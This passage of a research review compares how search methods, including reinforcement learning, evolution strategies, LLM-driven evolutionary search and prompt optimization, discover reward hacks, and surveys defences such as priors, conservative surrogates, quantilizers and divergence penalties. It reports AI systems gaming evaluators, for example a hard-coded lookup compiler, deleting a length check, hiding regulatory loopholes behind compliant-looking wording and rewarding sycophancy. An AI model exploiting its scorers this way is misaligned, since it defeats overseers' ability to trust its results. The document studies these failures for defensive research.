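In the short-answer test, GRPO, which learns which tokens go together, sometimes hacked the reward, while a search that learned no correlations never did. This could be because learning structure makes a search more dangerous. But the two methods also differ in where they add noise, whether they average over nearby models and whether they use gradients, and any of these could explain the result.

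Researchers could isolate the effect of learned correlations by giving the evolution strategy a way to learn them. A full covariance matrix is impossible for 7 billion weights, but they could train only a small set of added parameters and, on the same length reward, compare CMA-ES with an evolution strategy that uses a round Gaussian. Both searches would add noise to the weights and use no gradients. If CMA-ES reached the nonsense symbols in fewer evaluations, learned correlations would be a much more likely cause.

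The reverse experiment would keep policy gradients but add the noise to the weights instead of the tokens. The method that trains one model on responses from perturbed copies is close to this, though its published version gets rewards from majority votes among the responses. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses the same reward function for reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search, but a language model writes the search's variations, which also brings in knowledge from pretraining.

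## Search driven by language models

A blind mutation operator edits a program at random, and most random edits break it. A language model can instead read programs that have scored well and write a related one, which usually runs. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produced new mathematical results this way, and OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the cycle that these systems share. The system picks a parent program, usually one with a high score, and prompts a language model with the parent's code, a description of the problem and instructions to improve the program. The model replies with an edit. An evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and the system stores the program and its score for later rounds. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands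 of times. In Vesper, which Ishibashi and colleagues built, a coding agent writes the edit, so it can read other files, run the program and fix errors before it submits a candidate.

In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), Meyerson and colleagues compared this kind of search to an EDA. They put a few good candidates into a prompt and used the language model's continuations as the offspring. The candidates change the probabilities of what the model writes next, so they serve the same purpose as an EDA's fitting step. Given the rows 11001 and 10101 from Pelikan's example, the language model might continue with rows in which exactly one of the second and third switches is on, a rule that UMDA can't represent.

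A prompt holds very few candidates. In the OpenEvolve runs by Ishibashi and colleagues, each prompt included the three highest-scoring programs and two more for variety. BOA needed thousands of rows to learn a link among three switches. Five programs can't show much structure, so the model has to get most of it from pretraining, where it learned which pieces of code belong together.

Pretraining can also teach a model about the evaluator, since the model has probably read a lot of test code and discussions of how tests fail. A coding agent may also be able to open the file that computes its score. If a model has read the scoring code, its first proposal could include every change that a locked exploit needs, before the model has learned anything from its own scores.

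### The same model with and without earlier candidates

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) compared evolutionary search with independent sampling from the same language model, GPT-5 mini. The test set had two geometry problems and three computing problems, such as ordering database transactions. On each problem, three evolutionary systems each made 40 runs of 200 proposals. The model also wrote 8,000 independent programs per problem from the task description alone.

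Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving each the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues found that an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent program, because the evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive. At equal token budgets, independent sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts.

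With that correction and with exploits removed, evolution beat sampling by 5 percent or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of system and problem, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution won by 23 to 28 percent on the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible). On that problem, editing a good solution kept producing better ones.

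The size of the advantage also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution scored 30 percent higher on average across the three computing problems, and more than 50 percent higher on one of them. Evolution's scores were still rising when the supply of independent programs ran out, so a longer comparison might have favoured it more. But on most of the problems, GPT-5 mini did nearly as well with no history, which suggests that its training mattered more than what it learned during the run.

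These results concern legitimate scores, and there is less evidence on exploits. On the transaction problem, one evolutionary system appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of five, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted it. Once Oved and colleagues removed such programs, the advantage fell to 2 percent. The original fivefold gap suggests that independent sampling had not found the same exploit, unless Oved and colleagues had already removed such programs from its results.

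Even if none of the independent programs had found the exploit, the difference could be chance. The exploit won 3 of 120 evolutionary runs. The 120 runs made 24,000 proposals in total, so the rate was about one successful discovery per 8,000 proposals. If independent programs found the exploit at the same rate, a sample of 8,000 would still miss it about 37 percent of the time.

Vesper offers a comparison that does count hacks. Ishibashi and colleagues used it to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, with 40 million tokens per run. The agents could search a database of earlier trials in some runs but not in others. A second language model checked every candidate for hacks.

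| Model | Earlier trials available? | Candidates per run | Hacks per run | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 92 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 26 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0 | 0% |

With the stronger model, agents that had access to earlier trials produced three and a half times as many hacks for the same number of tokens. We would expect this if learning from earlier candidates made hacking more likely. The agents can't simply have copied hacks that the checker caught, because Vesper stores only programs that pass the check. But each row averages just two runs, and the checker may have made mistakes, so the experiment needs repeating.

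### Exploits in evolved programs

Some exploits that language models find are very simple. When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, which can take up as much memory as the model. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules for choosing which entries to discard. It scored each rule by how well the model answered questions using the remaining entries.

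One edit deleted the short piece of code that cut the list of entries to the permitted length. The resulting rule kept the whole cache and got an artificially high score. Poudel and colleagues then changed the evaluator to reject any output of the wrong size. This exploit takes a single deletion, like most of GenProg's passing patches, so blind mutation could easily have found it.

Another failure came from testing too narrow a range of conditions. Early rules evolved with only 12 percent of the cache discarded, and the best scored 85.5 out of 100 at that setting. When Poudel and colleagues discarded 25 percent, it fell about 20 points behind existing methods, and at 83 percent it was about 40 points behind. They then ran the search at 83 percent and gave it different measurements.

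AlphaEvolve has produced hacks that would be much harder to reach by random edits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve's developer, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but a candidate can still return something the function mishandles, such as a list with a redefined length.

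The researchers gave the mathematicians a second language model that checked each experiment for known kinds of hack before it started. This model caught many common hacks, but new ones still appeared during the runs. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users typically ran a short experiment, looked at what the search had exploited, changed the scoring and started again, much as Sims and Krcah did with their creatures.

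Changing the score to help the search can create a new gap between the score and the goal. In one exchange, a mathematician wanted a set of planes that cut every edge of a shape. AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score improved only when the whole construction worked, so the participants discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges. But the mathematician warned that a 99 percent solution to such a problem can be very different from a complete one, so a search might keep raising its score and still end up with a useless construction.

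Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models can "supercharge" existing failures of this kind. The redefined list is consistent with that view, but the deleted length limit can be explained without it. The mathematicians did not count hacks or run another kind of search on the same problems, so their study can't show how much faster AlphaEvolve finds hacks.

### How one exploit can take over

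An exploit with a very high score affects later candidates as well as the final answer, because the search also chooses parents by score. In the circle-packing runs, both Vesper and OpenEvolve divided their programs among five populations, called islands, with at most five programs on each. They drew 70 percent of parents from the top fifth by score. On a full island, the top fifth is a single program, so a hack that ranks first becomes the parent of about 70 percent of the island's new candidates. The systems also regularly copy the best programs to neighbouring islands, so the hack can spread.

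Oved and colleagues saw the search concentrate on an exploit in the transaction problem. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs were all versions of the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as the exploit. Because the search keeps editing and copying the exploit, most of the search effort goes into a solution nobody wants.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a hack can make the rest of a search "effectively meaningless", but in their experiments, at least one run in each setting found a very good packing despite the hacks. Without hack detection, the stronger model's runs reached scores above 10 billion, whereas a legitimate packing scores about 2.64. After the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best remaining packing scored 2.63599, the same as the best with detection. The separate islands may have helped the search keep finding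 good packings, as may drawing 30 percent of parents from lower-scoring programs. However, discarding scores above 3 would not remove a hack with a plausible score.

The flaw also depended on the evaluator. Oved and colleagues used a circle-packing evaluator that checks whether each packing is valid, and no winner in their 120 runs with GPT-5 mini was an exploit.

### Stronger and weaker models

In Vesper, only the stronger model hacked. The weaker model's smaller number of candidates can't explain this. It made about 376 candidates across its four runs with hack detection, and about 29 of them would have been hacks at the lower of the stronger model's hack rates, 7.8 percent.

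*SpecBench* seems to be evidence for the opposite, because weaker models had larger gaps between the share of visible tests their programs passed and the share of hidden tests. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents see tests for individual features, such as sorting or joining tables in a database, while hidden tests combine those features. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models passed far fewer of the hidden ones.

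The two results can both be true because they measure different things. Vesper's checker looks for programs that exploit the scoring code. In *SpecBench*, deliberate exploits were rare, and the most common problem was a program whose parts worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden tests, because the code for each feature didn't share information with the rest. A weaker model may leave a large gap between visible and hidden test scores because it can't build the whole system, while a stronger model may be better at finding and exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

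*SpecBench* also compares three ways of choosing which program to improve next. Linear always continues from the latest program and returns the last one. Autoresearch also follows one line of improvements but keeps the program with the best visible score. AIDE builds a tree of programs, returns to promising ones and explores several branches. Three of the benchmark's four authors, who all work at Weco AI, also wrote the AIDE paper, so they have an interest in how AIDE performs.

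No strategy was consistently safest. With the Codex agent, AIDE had the best hidden scores and Autoresearch had the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points with all three strategies. The choice of strategy mattered less than the model. All three strategies use a language model to write the programs, so the comparison doesn't test random mutation.

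The worst exploit occurred in a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Codex ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, AIDE had a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The language model's knowledge produced the exploit, but AIDE chose it for its higher visible score, as any search that keeps the highest scorer would have done.

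The gap also grew with the size of the task, by about 27 percentage points at the 90th percentile for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. Adding harder visible tests narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. When agents could see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

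### Loopholes in simulated rules

The most direct comparison of several searches on deliberately exploitable objectives uses SocioHack, the benchmark in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026). It contains 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two are based on real historical regulations, without the later amendments that closed loopholes. Twenty are synthetic, with loopholes the researchers planted. The last 20 are versions of the synthetic ones set in fictional worlds.

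The language model reads the rules and a description of how the simulation awards points, then writes a plan to score as highly as possible. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second language model translates the plan into a fixed set of actions, works out their consequences and calculates the score. The first model can't see the list of actions or the rules that determine their consequences.

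When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a *patch*, a new rule meant to close it, and adds the patch to the next prompt. Plans that violate a patch get no reward. This automates the cycle of fixing a score and rerunning the search.

The researchers gave four methods 60 rollouts per rule system, where a rollout is one complete plan:

- **Best-of-n** drew all 60 plans from the original model in one go, with no patches.
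- **Iterated prompting** used the same unchanged model but added each new patch to the prompt.
- **Evolutionary prompting** chose pairs of high-scoring plans and had the language model combine and mutate them.
- **Reinforcement learning** wrote six plans in each of ten rounds, saw the patches and updated the model's weights after every round.

The main measure was recall, the share of known loopholes that a method's plans matched.

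| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning led on the historical rules by 7.5 percentage points. It also had the highest precision there: 91 percent of its plans matched a known loophole, compared with 84 percent for best-of-n. On the synthetic rules, evolutionary prompting did slightly better. On the fictional rules, reinforcement learning trailed best-of-n, a method that does no learning, by 8.5 points and came third.

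The researchers' explanation is that real regulations contain many interacting loopholes, so continuing to adapt helps as patches close the first ones. The planted loopholes are more concentrated, and all the methods ran out of new ones quickly. Prior knowledge could also matter, because the historical loopholes are publicly documented and the model's pretraining data may have described them. In a case study of pharmaceutical patents, reinforcement learning found loopholes in roughly the order in which the United States had closed them, and then found others that pending bills would close. Reinforcement learning's lead disappeared on the fictional rules, which hide such clues.

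Patches make it hard to tell how much the weight updates helped. Best-of-n received no patches, so nothing pushed it away from a loophole it had already found, and it differs from reinforcement learning in both patches and weight updates. Iterated prompting avoids that problem because it received patches without weight updates, and it did 18 points worse than reinforcement learning on the historical rules. But it also did 11 points worse than best-of-n, so adding patches to the prompt of an unchanged model may have done more harm than good. Running reinforcement learning without patches would help separate the two effects.

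Some of the difference between reinforcement learning and iterated prompting was there from the start. The first strategy that reinforcement learning discovered covered 44 percent of the historical loopholes on average, compared with 43 percent for evolutionary prompting and 32 percent for iterated prompting. Reinforcement learning and iterated prompting started from the same model, and reinforcement learning had done little or no training by then, so its weight updates probably don't explain that part of the gap.

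These high figures for a single plan also show a weakness in the measure. A plan that covers many parts of the rules can match many loopholes at once, and one plan for airline tickets matched nine of the ten known loopholes. Reinforcement learning might therefore improve recall by making plans broader rather than by finding each loophole sooner. The language model that judged the matches agreed with human judgments on 93 of 100 test pairs, but the researchers acknowledge that it may give broad plans too much credit.

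### Carrying loopholes over to new rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* also tested whether learning carries over to new rules by training a model only on the historical rules and evaluating it on the synthetic and fictional ones. On both sets, the best version of this model beat reinforcement learning applied directly to those rules by more than 15 percentage points, and it outperformed every other method in the table.

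The comparison favours the transferred model in two ways. It had already used many rollouts on the historical rules, and its reported result comes from the best of several versions saved during training. Even so, the result suggests that the model had learned something general about finding loopholes through reinforcement learning, whereas blind mutation would start from scratch on every new set of rules.

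### Why the training-time defences did little

Ordinary reinforcement learning found 70 percent of the known loopholes in three of the historical rule systems. Adding penalties on KL divergence from the original model gave recalls between 67 and 73 percent. Rewarding varied output gave between 63 and 73 percent, and regularly resetting the trained weights gave 67 percent. Making the model's output less random lowered recall the most, to 57 percent, while making it more random raised recall to 80 percent.

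The best-of-n result helps explain why the KL penalty had only a weak effect. The original model found more than half of the historical loopholes without any training, and keeping a trained model close to the original can't remove plans that the original already writes. In the short-answer experiment, by contrast, a KL penalty stopped GRPO from producing answers in nonsense symbols, which the original model would rarely have written.

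Larger penalties for bad outcomes didn't help much either. Multiplying the negative points in the scoring rules by up to 20 across all the historical systems delayed the first loophole, but overall recall stayed about the same. Measuring only the time to the first exploit would therefore overstate how well this defence worked.

When training on five rule systems was extended from 10 to 100 rounds, the highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes, reaching between 12 and 65 distinct ones per system. Many later plans used the same basic mechanism as earlier ones, in language that looked more compliant with the patches. Repeated patching could therefore make an exploit harder for people to notice without removing it.

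The model's safeguards offered little protection. It often refused when the researchers asked directly for a loophole, but it almost never refused when they asked for a high-scoring plan. When they later asked it to review the loopholes that reinforcement learning had found, it flagged only 37 percent of them as exploitable.

Reinforcement learning on four other open models found 46 to 52 percent of the historical loopholes. All four did worse than best-of-n with the main model. As in *SpecBench*, the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the choice of search method.

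### Optimizing a prompt instead of the weights

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with GEPA, a method that improves a model's written instructions without changing its weights. In each round, GEPA runs the model on a few tasks with the current instructions. A stronger language model, the optimizer, reads the answers and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and keeps it. To prevent one version from dominating the search, GEPA picks the instructions to start each round from among all versions that do best on at least one task.

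They used three settings with flawed rewards:

- In Hinted MMLU, half the multiple-choice questions contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward goes to answers that follow the hint.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, the model earns a reward for agreeing with a delusional idea, but only if the user trusts AI.
- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases and then has to criticize its own answer. The grader reads the criticism, so leaving it out can raise the score.

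Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA. In Targeted Sycophancy, for instance, its configuration allowed up to 160,000 answers, while GEPA was limited to 1,000 evaluations. But reinforcement learning usually ended with a higher proxy reward, and in two of the three settings no prompt fully matched it. Which method looks more dangerous therefore depends on whether one compares the number of model calls or the final reward.

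The count of calls makes GEPA look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the optimizer. The optimizers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all much stronger than the model they were instructing. A frontier model may recognize the pattern at once from a handful of answers and their rewards. On Hinted MMLU, 95 percent of GEPA's prompts mentioned the correct hack. Reinforcement learning had to strengthen the same behaviour through thousands of rewarded answers.

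GEPA's hacks were also easier for people to find. A person can read the whole strategy in one prompt, while reinforcement learning spreads it across billions of weights. Biddulph and Carroll had another language model look for the hack in GEPA's prompts and in the reasoning that the reinforcement-learning models wrote before answering. Among models that hacked often, the hack was stated more consistently in the prompts than in the reasoning in all three settings.

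Most of the GEPA runs told the optimizer to look for hacks, so we would expect its prompts to state them. Without that instruction, prompts still stated the hack more often than reinforcement-learning models did in their reasoning, but there was much less data. Only one such run in Word Chain hacked more than 60 percent of the time. Its prompts stated the hack in 32 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent for prompts from optimizers told to look for hacks and 1 percent for the reinforcement-learning models' reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll also deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning about them. When an exploit is complex enough that a model has to work out what to do, its reasoning might be just as revealing as a prompt.

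Written instructions are also easier to repair. In Word Chain, a language model deleted the parts of the prompts that caused hacking, and the hacking rate fell from 47 to 25 percent while the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49. But the researchers had described the hack to that model. When they gave it just a general definition of hacking, the rate fell only to 43 percent. Some prompts also encouraged hacking indirectly. One told the model being prompted to use scientific-sounding jargon, which led it to support users' delusions even though the prompt didn't tell it to agree with them.

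The optimizers often avoided proposing hacks, which Biddulph and Carroll attribute to the optimizers' alignment training. When the optimizers were not told to look for hacks, only one of nine runs in Targeted Sycophancy and one of nine in Word Chain produced prompts that led to hacking more than 60 percent of the time. Telling them to look raised the final reward in all three settings, although only the increase on Hinted MMLU was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of these searches probably missed high-scoring hacks because the optimizer tended to avoid them.

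## When a learned model restrains the search

GEPA's optimizers probably avoided some hacks because their developers had trained them on more than the reward they were maximizing. Similarly, a search that has learned what ordinary candidates look like may avoid the unusual ones that scorers tend to rate wrongly, which would make exploits less likely.

Whether a learned model restrains the search depends largely on what it learned from. BOA and CMA-ES fit their distributions to the highest-scoring designs in their own searches. If the scorer overrates a design enough to put it among these, the model learns to produce more like it. A model fitted to data that people trust for reasons other than the score, such as proteins that somebody has made and measured, doesn't learn to reproduce the scorer's mistakes in this way.

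### A protein search with a prior

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, used both kinds of model in an EDA for designing proteins. Their surrogate, which they call an oracle, predicts a property such as how brightly a protein fluoresces and gives the uncertainty of its prediction. Their *prior* is a neural network that generates sequences like the ones the oracle was trained on, so it favours proteins for which the oracle's predictions should be reliable.

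The method, CbAS, starts with a search distribution that is a copy of the prior. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of sequences from the search distribution and predict the property for each.
2. Set a threshold at a high percentile of the predictions.
3. Give each sequence x the weight [p(x) / q(x)] × P(property ≥ threshold | x).
4. Retrain the search distribution on the weighted sequences.

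Here p(x) is the sequence's probability under the fixed prior, and q(x) is its probability under the current search distribution. The last factor is the oracle's estimate of the probability that the sequence passes the threshold. With that factor alone, this would be an ordinary EDA. The ratio p/q reduces the weight of any sequence that the search produces more often than the prior would.

Suppose an ordinary type of protein has a prior probability of 0.1 and a 50 percent chance of passing a fixed threshold. An odd type that the oracle overrates has a prior probability of 0.0001 and always passes. Without the ratio, the odds of the odd type to the ordinary type double every generation, so the odd type overtakes after ten. With the ratio, the odds stay at 1 to 500 (0.0001 × 1 to 0.1 × 0.5), however long the search runs.

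This protection weakens as the threshold rises. If the ordinary type passes once in 100,000 times and the odd type still always passes, the odd type becomes 100 times as common as the ordinary type among the proteins that pass. The prior therefore works only if the oracle's predictions for odd proteins are uncertain enough.

Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on simulated protein fluorescence, where a statistical model fitted to measurements of real proteins supplied the true scores. They trained the oracles, which predict fluorescence, on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data, so the oracles had to extrapolate to anything brighter. Even an oracle that combined 20 networks was severely biased on these brighter sequences. They ran each search method three times with each of three oracles, drawing up to 10,000 sequences per run.

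CbAS reached higher true fluorescence than the seven other methods. The three methods with no prior were "led astray" into regions where the oracle was unreliable. One of them, DbAS, retrains a generative network on weighted samples, as CbAS does, but leaves out the ratio p/q. Both methods can learn which parts of a protein go together, so linkage learning alone doesn't explain why DbAS went wrong. The test didn't include blind mutation, so it can't show whether DbAS did worse than a search that learned nothing.

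### Seven design problems

A later benchmark that includes CMA-ES is less favourable to CbAS. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, gave each method a fixed set of past designs with their scores and allowed no new measurements during the search. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the researchers then looked up or computed their true scores. The figures are averages over eight trials, comparable only within a row.

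| Problem | Best past design | CMA-ES, best of 128 | CbAS, best of 128 | CMA-ES, median | CbAS, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.054 | 0.865 | 0.047 | 0.852 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.537 | 0.428 |
| DNA for ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.707 | 0.694 | 0.612 | 0.572 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.379 | 0.111 |
| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 1.214 | 0.876 | −0.045 | 0.384 |
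| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.724 | 0.892 | 0.684 | 0.753 |
| Controller for the Hopper robot | 1.000 | 0.604 | 0.141 | −0.033 | 0.015 |

CMA-ES performed very poorly on the fluorescent protein, where it seems to have exploited its surrogate. Its lack of a prior can't fully explain this, because plain gradient ascent on a surrogate also has no prior and reached 0.864. On the Ant robot, CMA-ES proposed the best design, but its median was below zero. Someone who can test all 128 designs would therefore prefer CMA-ES, but would prefer CbAS if they had to build one at random.

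CbAS failed on the Hopper controller, where a design consists of 5,126 network weights and the data contained only 3,200 examples. Trabucco and colleagues point out that modelling the whole set of valid designs can be extremely hard. A poor prior may exclude good designs along with the exploits, or fail to exclude the exploits.

### Changing the scorer

Other restraints don't need a model of plausible candidates. Examples include the higher temperature in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator and, possibly, the smoothing in evolution strategies. Trabucco and colleagues' own method, *conservative objective models* (COMs), trains the surrogate to give lower scores to designs that it would otherwise overrate. It minimizes

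½ × (average squared error) + α × (average prediction on suspect designs − average prediction on past designs)

The method finds suspect designs by starting from past designs and taking 50 steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate's prediction. Training then lowers the predictions for the resulting designs and raises them for the past designs, with α setting the strength of this adjustment. Trabucco and colleagues prove that the average prediction for designs found this way is no higher than their average true score, under several assumptions that include a large enough α.

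COMs raised the median true score over plain gradient ascent from 0.092 to 0.375 on the Hopper controller and from 0.134 to 0.519 on the Ant robot. Its conservatism lowered the median where the ordinary surrogate was already good enough, from 0.476 to 0.386 on the superconductor problem and from 0.609 to 0.497 on the DNA-binding problem.

The correction also covers only the designs that 50 steps of gradient ascent can reach, which is why COMs takes the same number of steps when it searches for the final design. CMA-ES might reach overrated designs elsewhere, so combining it with COMs would probably require using CMA-ES to find the suspect designs during training as well.

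Another way to change the scorer is to reduce a candidate's value when the estimates disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses

adjusted value = μ / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

where μ is the average value that several models estimate for an action, σ_m is the disagreement among those models and σ_h is the disagreement among human annotators. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. With λ = 5 and α = β = 0.5, an action with μ = 8, σ_m = 0.2 and σ_h = 2 has an adjusted value of 1.2. An action with μ = 5, the same σ_m and no disagreement among annotators has a value of 3.3, so the agent prefers it.

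Singha tested this in small grid worlds with trap squares that gave a high observed reward but lowered the true reward. In the largest grid, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the final 100 episodes, and the agent with discounting visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6 percent. In the smallest grid, discounting cut the observed return from 57.8 to 9.1. The true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0 but stayed negative.

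The annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to give erratic rewards at the traps, so σ_h marked the exploits in advance. Disagreement among the models helped even without σ_h: the agent then averaged 4 trap hits in the final evaluation, compared with 16.2 for the ordinary agent and about zero for the full method. However, models trained on the same data can share an error, as Brookes and colleagues' 20 networks did, and then they disagree little. The formula also makes an uncertain bad action look better when its value is negative, since dividing −8 by 6.5 gives −1.2.

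### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a restraint that doesn't require anyone to know where the scorer fails. Her proposal, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is the *quantilizer*. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Every action in that top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. Expected harm can therefore be at most 1/q times its level under the base distribution. Suppose one base action in 1,000 causes a disaster, and a disaster counts as a harm of 1. The base harm is 0.001, and with q = 0.01 the bound is

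0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

The quantilizer reaches this bound if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 percent, because one in ten of those top actions is then a disaster. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm scores higher on the proxy.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because the chance that an action appears at all in n draws is at most n times its base probability. So best-of-100 can't multiply expected harm by more than 100 either. The ideal refitting search described earlier makes its top candidates four times as likely in each generation, so after five generations and 500 evaluations the factor is 1,024. The bound on the chance of disaster is then above 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

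The guarantee assumes that a base distribution with low average harm is available. It also assumes that harm is never negative, a condition stated in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*. If hidden harms average 0.101 and hidden benefits average 0.1, the net harm is only 0.001. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones and cause an expected harm of 10.1. *When to use quantilization* describes allowing both hidden harms and hidden benefits as more realistic for a fully general, autonomous task.

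Quantilizing also limits risk less effectively when it is applied separately to each choice in a series. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 0.001, so the base risk is one in a million. Quantilizing each choice with q = 0.01 can raise each probability to 0.1 and the risk to one in 100, which is 10,000 times the base risk. Ranking whole plans instead of single actions would limit the risk to 100 times the base risk.

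The cap also applies to good solutions. If an excellent design has a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it with probability at most one in 10,000. Learned linkage is valuable mainly because it can make such rare combinations common, so a quantilizer loses much of that benefit.

### KL penalties and a stricter alternative

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective, which is to maximize

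average reward − τ × D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(reward/τ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Unlike a quantilizer, this penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become. With τ = 0.1, an exploit that scores one point more than the other answers becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to them. If its probability started at one in a million, it ends at about 2 percent. An exploit that scores two points more becomes about 485 million times as likely relative to the others, so from the same starting probability, the model gives it almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would keep the probability of either exploit at or below one in 10,000.

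The reference also has to stay fixed. Brookes and colleagues note that some methods limit the KL divergence only between one iteration and the next, which doesn't restrain the search overall. Many small steps in one direction can still take the search far from where it started.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing the square root of the χ² divergence instead. They compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, whereas ordinary KL penalties compare only the actions. In their insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can still drive glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

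Their guarantee uses the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. With gains measured in standard deviations under that policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

For r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. With the same proxy gain and a divergence of 9, the bound would be negative, so the true reward could have fallen. The proof also requires that the policy only does things the base policy might also do.

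They tested the penalties on three of the flawed rewards from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's simulators and on a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with the traffic and insulin rewards in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
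| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that came with optimizing the proxy alone, but the KL penalty left the pandemic and insulin policies about where they started. The χ² penalty achieved roughly 85 percent of the possible improvement on traffic and insulin but only 11 percent on the pandemic, where the proxy omitted the political cost of decisions.

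These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, judged by the true reward, which developers wouldn't have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also found that policies trained with the χ² penalty still visited situations that the base policy never reached. The penalty for such visits is unlimited in theory, but the network that estimates the divergence had too little training to detect them. More training greatly reduced the visits.

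Their own method trains a policy against the worst reward function that still has a given correlation with the proxy. Its worst-case results were better, but they acknowledge that considering too wide a range of reward functions can make a policy overly cautious. They also tried an ensemble of reward models on a language model, which gave only a limited improvement in true reward over the base policy.

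### Exploits inside the trusted region

This kind of restraint can't remove an exploit that the trusted distribution already produces. In the earlier example with three answers, the worst answer has a probability of 0.02 and the highest proxy score. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns it 4 percent of the time and the best answer 96 percent of the time, for an average quality of 0.88. With q = 0.1, the average falls to 0.80. With q = 0.02 or less, the quantilizer always returns the worst answer, so it does worse than sampling from the base distribution, where the average quality is 0.74.

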